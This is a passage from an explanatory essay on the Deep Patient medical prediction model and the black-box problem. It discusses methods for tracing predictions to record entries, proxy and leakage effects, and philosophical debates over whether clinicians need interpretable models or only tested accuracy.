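### Why this case and not another

Most other examples of the black-box problem were weaker than Deep Patient. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, made a move that baffled everyone watching, but as Winfield told Scientific American, that "doesn't matter in the game of go". In another feature in the same magazine, the Oxford computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi used a hypothetical medical case. He imagined a network trained on old mammograms that learned to recognise signs of future breast cancer unknown to doctors. It might then identify a healthy woman's tissue as already cancerous.

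Deep Patient was a real system close to Vedaldi's imaginary case. It came from a famous New York hospital and used the records of about 700,000 patients. Schizophrenia also made the story more gripping than most diseases would have. It is frightening and its causes are poorly understood, so readers could easily believe that a computer had found something psychiatrists had missed. Hypertension would not have had the same effect, and the model was bad at predicting it.

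Dudley's candour also helped. As head of the team, he had said in a short, easily quoted sentence that they did not understand their own system. That accusation often comes from critics, and the company or laboratory can dispute it.

The lack of an explanation also helped make Deep Patient a standard example. There appears to be no published account of which record entries drove its predictions of schizophrenia, and outsiders could not easily check because the records were confidential. Most of the mystery would have gone if the predictions had turned out to depend on prescriptions for antipsychotic drugs, while an unknown early symptom would have made Deep Patient famous for a medical discovery instead.

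This let writers use the case for opposite purposes, sometimes within a few lines. In an article for an online professional community, Mark Watts wrote that Dudley's sentence "sums up the AI black box problem". He then pointed out that medicine already accepts black boxes, since electroconvulsive therapy is highly effective against severe depression even though nobody knows how it works.

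## Could its predictions be explained, and do doctors need them to be?

Dudley said that his team did not know how its models work, and he could have meant several things. The team knew how it had built the system, but it did not report which entries in a patient's record led to any particular prediction. It also did not explain why those entries are associated with the disease, which is a question for medical research.

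Suppose the program gave a man a high risk of liver cancer because his record contained many liver tests. Someone with a copy of the program could find out that the tests had raised his score. But nobody could tell from the program's 21 million weights whether doctors had ordered the tests because they suspected cancer or because he drank heavily.

### Tracing a prediction back to the record

A group in Antwerp soon showed that this kind of network's predictions can be traced back to its inputs. Sushil, Šuster and colleagues described the method in *Unsupervised patient representations from clinical notes with interpretable classification decisions* (2017), and more fully in *Patient representation learning and interpretable evaluation using clinical notes* (2018). They trained a denoising autoencoder on the notes of 24,650 hospital patients from a public critical-care database. In the 2017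 version, the autoencoder reduced 71,001 word scores per patient to 800 numbers, which separate neural networks used to predict death, the main type of diagnosis or procedure, and the patient's sex.

To find out which words mattered, the group calculated how much a prediction would change if a word's score changed slightly. The effect passes through the 800 numbers, so the calculation uses the chain rule from calculus:

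∂o/∂zᵢ = Σⱼ (∂o/∂Rⱼ) × (∂Rⱼ/∂zᵢ)

Here o is the prediction, zᵢ is the score of word i, and Rⱼ is one of the 800 numbers. If R₁ rises by 0.2 for each unit increase in the score of "dopamine", and the prediction rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in R₁, then the word's influence through R₁ is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Adding up its influence through all 800 numbers gives the word's total influence.

The results were mostly sensible. For one patient who died in hospital, the influential words included "dopamine" and "vasopressin", two drugs used to raise blood pressure, and "dnr", for "do not resuscitate". For the same patient, a comparison model that used the original words had relied on "expired", "autopsy" and "morgue". The group had removed the discharge reports to hide the outcome, but other notes still mentioned the death. The comparison model had the higher AUC-ROC for deaths in hospital, 0.946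 against 0.919, partly because the outcome had leaked into its input. Deep Patient's schizophrenia predictions may have benefited from a similar leak.

Sushil and colleagues also found that missing words often mattered. For a patient who died within a month of leaving hospital, most of the words with the greatest influence did not appear in the notes. The network identified a man partly by the absence of words associated with women. A list of the most important entries in a patient's file would not include such evidence.

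The Antwerp method would not work on Deep Patient without changes, because Deep Patient's second stage was a random forest. A decision tree's output changes only when an input crosses a threshold, so the slope used in the chain rule is zero almost everywhere. But the Mount Sinai team could have deleted an entry from a patient's record, rerun both stages and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They would have had to delete related entries together, because the autoencoder had learned to fill in blanks and might have made up for a missing antipsychotic prescription by using a psychiatric diagnosis elsewhere in the record.

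### What a newer model's builders found

Delphi-2M, a disease-prediction model published in Nature in September 2025, shows what such an examination can find. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict a person's next diagnosis and when it will come. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The model covers 1,256 diagnoses and death, but has only 2.2 million weights, about a tenth as many as Deep Patient's network.

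Its average AUC-ROC was about 0.76, falling to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. The team also tested the model on another country's records and compared it with existing clinical measures, neither of which the Deep Patient study did. Without retraining, the model scored 0.67 on records from 1.93 million Danes, compared with 0.69 in a later test on British participants. It did about as well as the risk scores doctors use for cardiovascular disease and dementia, but for diabetes it did worse than a single blood test, haemoglobin A1C.

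The team examined individual predictions with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the entries that produced it. For example, a patient's predicted risk might be 1% with neither of two diagnoses on file, 2% with only the first, 3% with only the second and 6% with both. Adding the first diagnosis raises the risk by 1 point if the second is absent and by 3 points if it is present, so SHAP credits the first with the average, 2 points. The second gets 3 points by the same method, and the two credits add up to the full 5-point rise.

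In one case, SHAP showed that a series of digestive diseases had raised a person's predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. Across many people, it showed that cancer raised the predicted risk of death for years, while the effect of septicaemia (blood poisoning) faded quickly. Both patterns make medical sense.

The team also found that Delphi-2M's predictions partly reflected how the data were collected. UK Biobank combines hospital records, family doctors' records, disease registries and participants' own reports, but not every source is available for every person. Participants with any hospital record had predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, for diseases that appear only in hospital data. For septicaemia, for example, 93% of diagnoses came from hospitals. People who have been in hospital do tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues concluded that incomplete records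 caused some of the difference. They warned against treating the model's associations as causes that doctors could act on. According to Nature Asia, they also said that nobody should use the model directly for medical decisions without further validation.

SHAP shows which inputs mattered, but not what concepts a model has formed from them. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) describes a way to look for these concepts in FlatASCEND, a health-record model with 14.5 million weights. A second network rewrites the model's internal numbers as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The aim is for each feature to have a recognisable clinical meaning. The study found that different prediction tasks relied on different features. Researchers could try the same method on Deep Patient's 500 numbers.

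Explanations can also give credit to evidence that does not exist. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) calls this "phantom attribution". If a model predicts Alzheimer's disease from several kinds of test and a patient never had a brain scan, the explanation may still attribute part of the prediction to the scan. The study compares five ways of handling missing data by how much credit each one gives to absent tests. The Antwerp group's finding is different, because a word's absence from a patient's notes is a real fact about those notes.

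### Sullivan's argument about understanding

Even a perfect list of influential entries would not explain why they are associated with a disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan uses Deep Patient as her main case to argue that "link uncertainty" is a bigger obstacle than opacity to understanding disease through such a model. By link uncertainty she means a lack of scientific evidence connecting what the model has learned to what happens in the world.

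She begins with a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling put two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. The board soon became segregated. Schelling had shown how segregation could arise from mild personal preferences, but not that it does arise this way in real cities. Showing that required evidence about why people move house, which even a complete record of the coins' moves could not provide. Researchers gathered some of that evidence only many years later.

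Sullivan says Deep Patient is in a similar position. It shows that many diseases can be predicted from hospital records, but not why a particular patient became ill. She compares it with two other neural networks that she considers equally opaque.

The first classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma, a skin cancer, and use it to decide when to take a biopsy. The model's results therefore fit existing medical knowledge and can help a doctor explain why a mole needs attention. Its training images showed mainly white skin, so it is unreliable on other skin tones, but Sullivan treats this as a limit on where the model applies.

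The second network predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both facial features and sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network offers no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

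Sullivan places Deep Patient between the two. Doctors know a good deal about how earlier conditions lead to later ones, but the model may also have picked up patterns in how doctors work. She points to its poor score on uncomplicated diabetes, which Miotto and colleagues attributed to routine testing. She thinks this suggests that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

Her comparison shows that equally opaque models can differ greatly in what people can learn from them. It is less convincing as a reason to worry little about Deep Patient's opacity. Doctors know that melanoma changes a mole's appearance, but a particular network might still be responding to a ruler they place beside suspicious moles rather than to the moles themselves.

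Sullivan accepts that someone should check for such things. She recommends saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result, and gives the example of a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. She argues that once researchers know roughly what a model uses, finer detail adds little. But nobody seems to have published even a rough account of what Deep Patient uses to make its predictions. Sullivan also suggests that the patterns it found could give researchers hypotheses to test, though someone would have to identify the patterns first.

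### Finding proxies from the outside

A proxy is something that goes along with a disease in the data without being part of it, such as a doctor's decision to order a test. Researchers can find some proxies without looking inside a model. The explanation for the diabetes result, for example, was based only on the scores and knowledge of what the data contained. The result is fairly weak evidence, though, because the low score may have other causes. At most, it shows that test counts didn't help much with diabetes, not that the model relied on them for other diseases.

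A better test would be to retrain the system without the test counts. If its score for liver cancer fell sharply, the counts probably contributed a lot. Researchers could also test the model at a hospital where doctors order tests differently. The Delphi-2M team found the effect of hospital records partly by comparing predictions for people with and without hospital data, which requires no access to the model's weights.

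These tests all depend on someone suspecting a particular proxy. Tracing methods can reveal proxies nobody thought of, as when the Antwerp group found "morgue" in notes it had tried to clear of such clues. But tracing can't show whether an entry is a proxy. A high count of liver tests could reflect a doctor's suspicion, a long illness or both, and working out which takes knowledge of the hospital.

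### Is tested accuracy enough?

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks doctors can use a model responsibly without knowing its reasons. Doctors already do this with drugs. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing why it works. A doctor's judgement about a patient can also be as hard for others to examine as a model's prediction.

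London also points out that convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast and surrounding tissue, on the theory that taking out more tissue would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London would have regulators approve each AI system only for specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, after tests at several sites and trials comparing it with current care. He calls it "simply a lethal prejudice" to choose a simpler but less accurate model without evidence that it benefits patients in some other way.

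Critics often cite the case of pneumonia and asthma. Rich Caruana and colleagues worked on models that predict which pneumonia patients will die, and the data suggested that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home could have discharged the patients in most danger. Caruana's group preferred a more transparent model, even if it was somewhat less accurate, because people could see how it treated asthma and correct it.

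London replies that the prediction was right because asthmatic patients were less likely to die, given the care they normally received. It would be a mistake to use a forecast of deaths under current care to decide who needs care, and he thinks each model should be used only for the decision it has been tested for. This is a good answer to the case as critics usually present it. However, Caruana's group could easily recognise the problem because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous. Many similar problems could go unnoticed among Deep Patient's 41,072 variables.

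Deep Patient predicted which diagnoses Mount Sinai's doctors would enter under their usual practice. In London's view, a hospital could reasonably use it for that if it passed the right tests. Choosing patients for cancer screening would be a different task, in which it might rank highest the people doctors already suspected of having cancer and lowest those they had overlooked. Deep Patient does not meet London's standard for either use, because nobody tested it in patient care. The comparison with lithium supports using opaque treatments that have been shown to work, and Dudley similarly said that clinical trials should come first.

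Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that London puts too much weight on accuracy. A prediction helps a patient only if a doctor uses it well. People often reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Experts are especially prone to it when a program seems opaque. Doctors might therefore ignore an accurate black box but act on a slightly less accurate model that they understand, in which case insisting on the most accurate model could lead to more deaths.

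Hatherley and colleagues also note that accuracy is not always what doctors want most. In one study, some pathologists wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas of an image, so that they could judge those areas themselves. But the paper also cites a study of citizens' juries whose members cared less about explanations in healthcare than in other settings. Its argument shows that a more accurate model may fail to help patients, but not that interpretable models generally help them more.

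Deep Patient would have given a doctor a number, such as a 0.7 chance of liver cancer. A high number might save the patient's life if it reflected an abnormality that nobody had followed up, but it would add little if it came from a scan that the doctor had ordered the week before. The doctor could not tell from the number alone which of these was the reason.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that anyone has to choose between accuracy and interpretability. As Hatherley and colleagues report, she argues that simpler models can usually match neural networks when the data consist of meaningful items, as medical data often do. She would rule out black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless their makers can show that no interpretable model is as accurate.

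The Deep Patient study did not make that comparison. Even its raw-feature baseline used forests of 100 trees, which nobody could easily follow. In the later Chicago study, LASSO regression beat the autoencoder's features, which gives Rudin some support, although the data there were tidier. But a regression that uses hundreds of variables may not be easy to follow either.

### Explanations after the fact

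SHAP and saliency maps are post hoc methods, which explain a black box's prediction after the model has made it. Critics object that these explanations only approximate what the model did. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model itself, so nobody would need the original. Others call such explanations "fool's gold", because they can reassure doctors without giving them real understanding. One research group found that some methods produced convincing explanations even for untrained networks.

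Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring answer this objection in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, a 2025 paper in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report. They accept that the explanations are approximate but argue that they can still be useful. Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a decision, and people rely on them anyway. In one experiment, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the program highlighted the areas behind its predictions. They were also more likely to follow the program when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

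In other experiments, however, explanations made people more likely to accept a program's mistakes, and in at least one, people and programs together did worse with explanations than without them. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring suggest precautions, such as having doctors make their own judgement before they see the program's. They do not think explanations alone can solve the black-box problem, and they also want training for doctors and continued monitoring of systems in use.

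The objection that explanations are only approximate applies most strongly when they come from a simpler model used in place of the original. Deleting an entry from a patient's record and running Deep Patient again would show exactly how it responds to that change. If even a rough explanation for a schizophrenia prediction had pointed to an antipsychotic prescription, a doctor could have seen that the program was probably repeating what a colleague already knew. But a list of plausible symptoms might have made a wrong prediction more persuasive. To find out which effect was stronger, researchers would have had to give some doctors the predictions alone and others the predictions with explanations, then compare how their patients fared.
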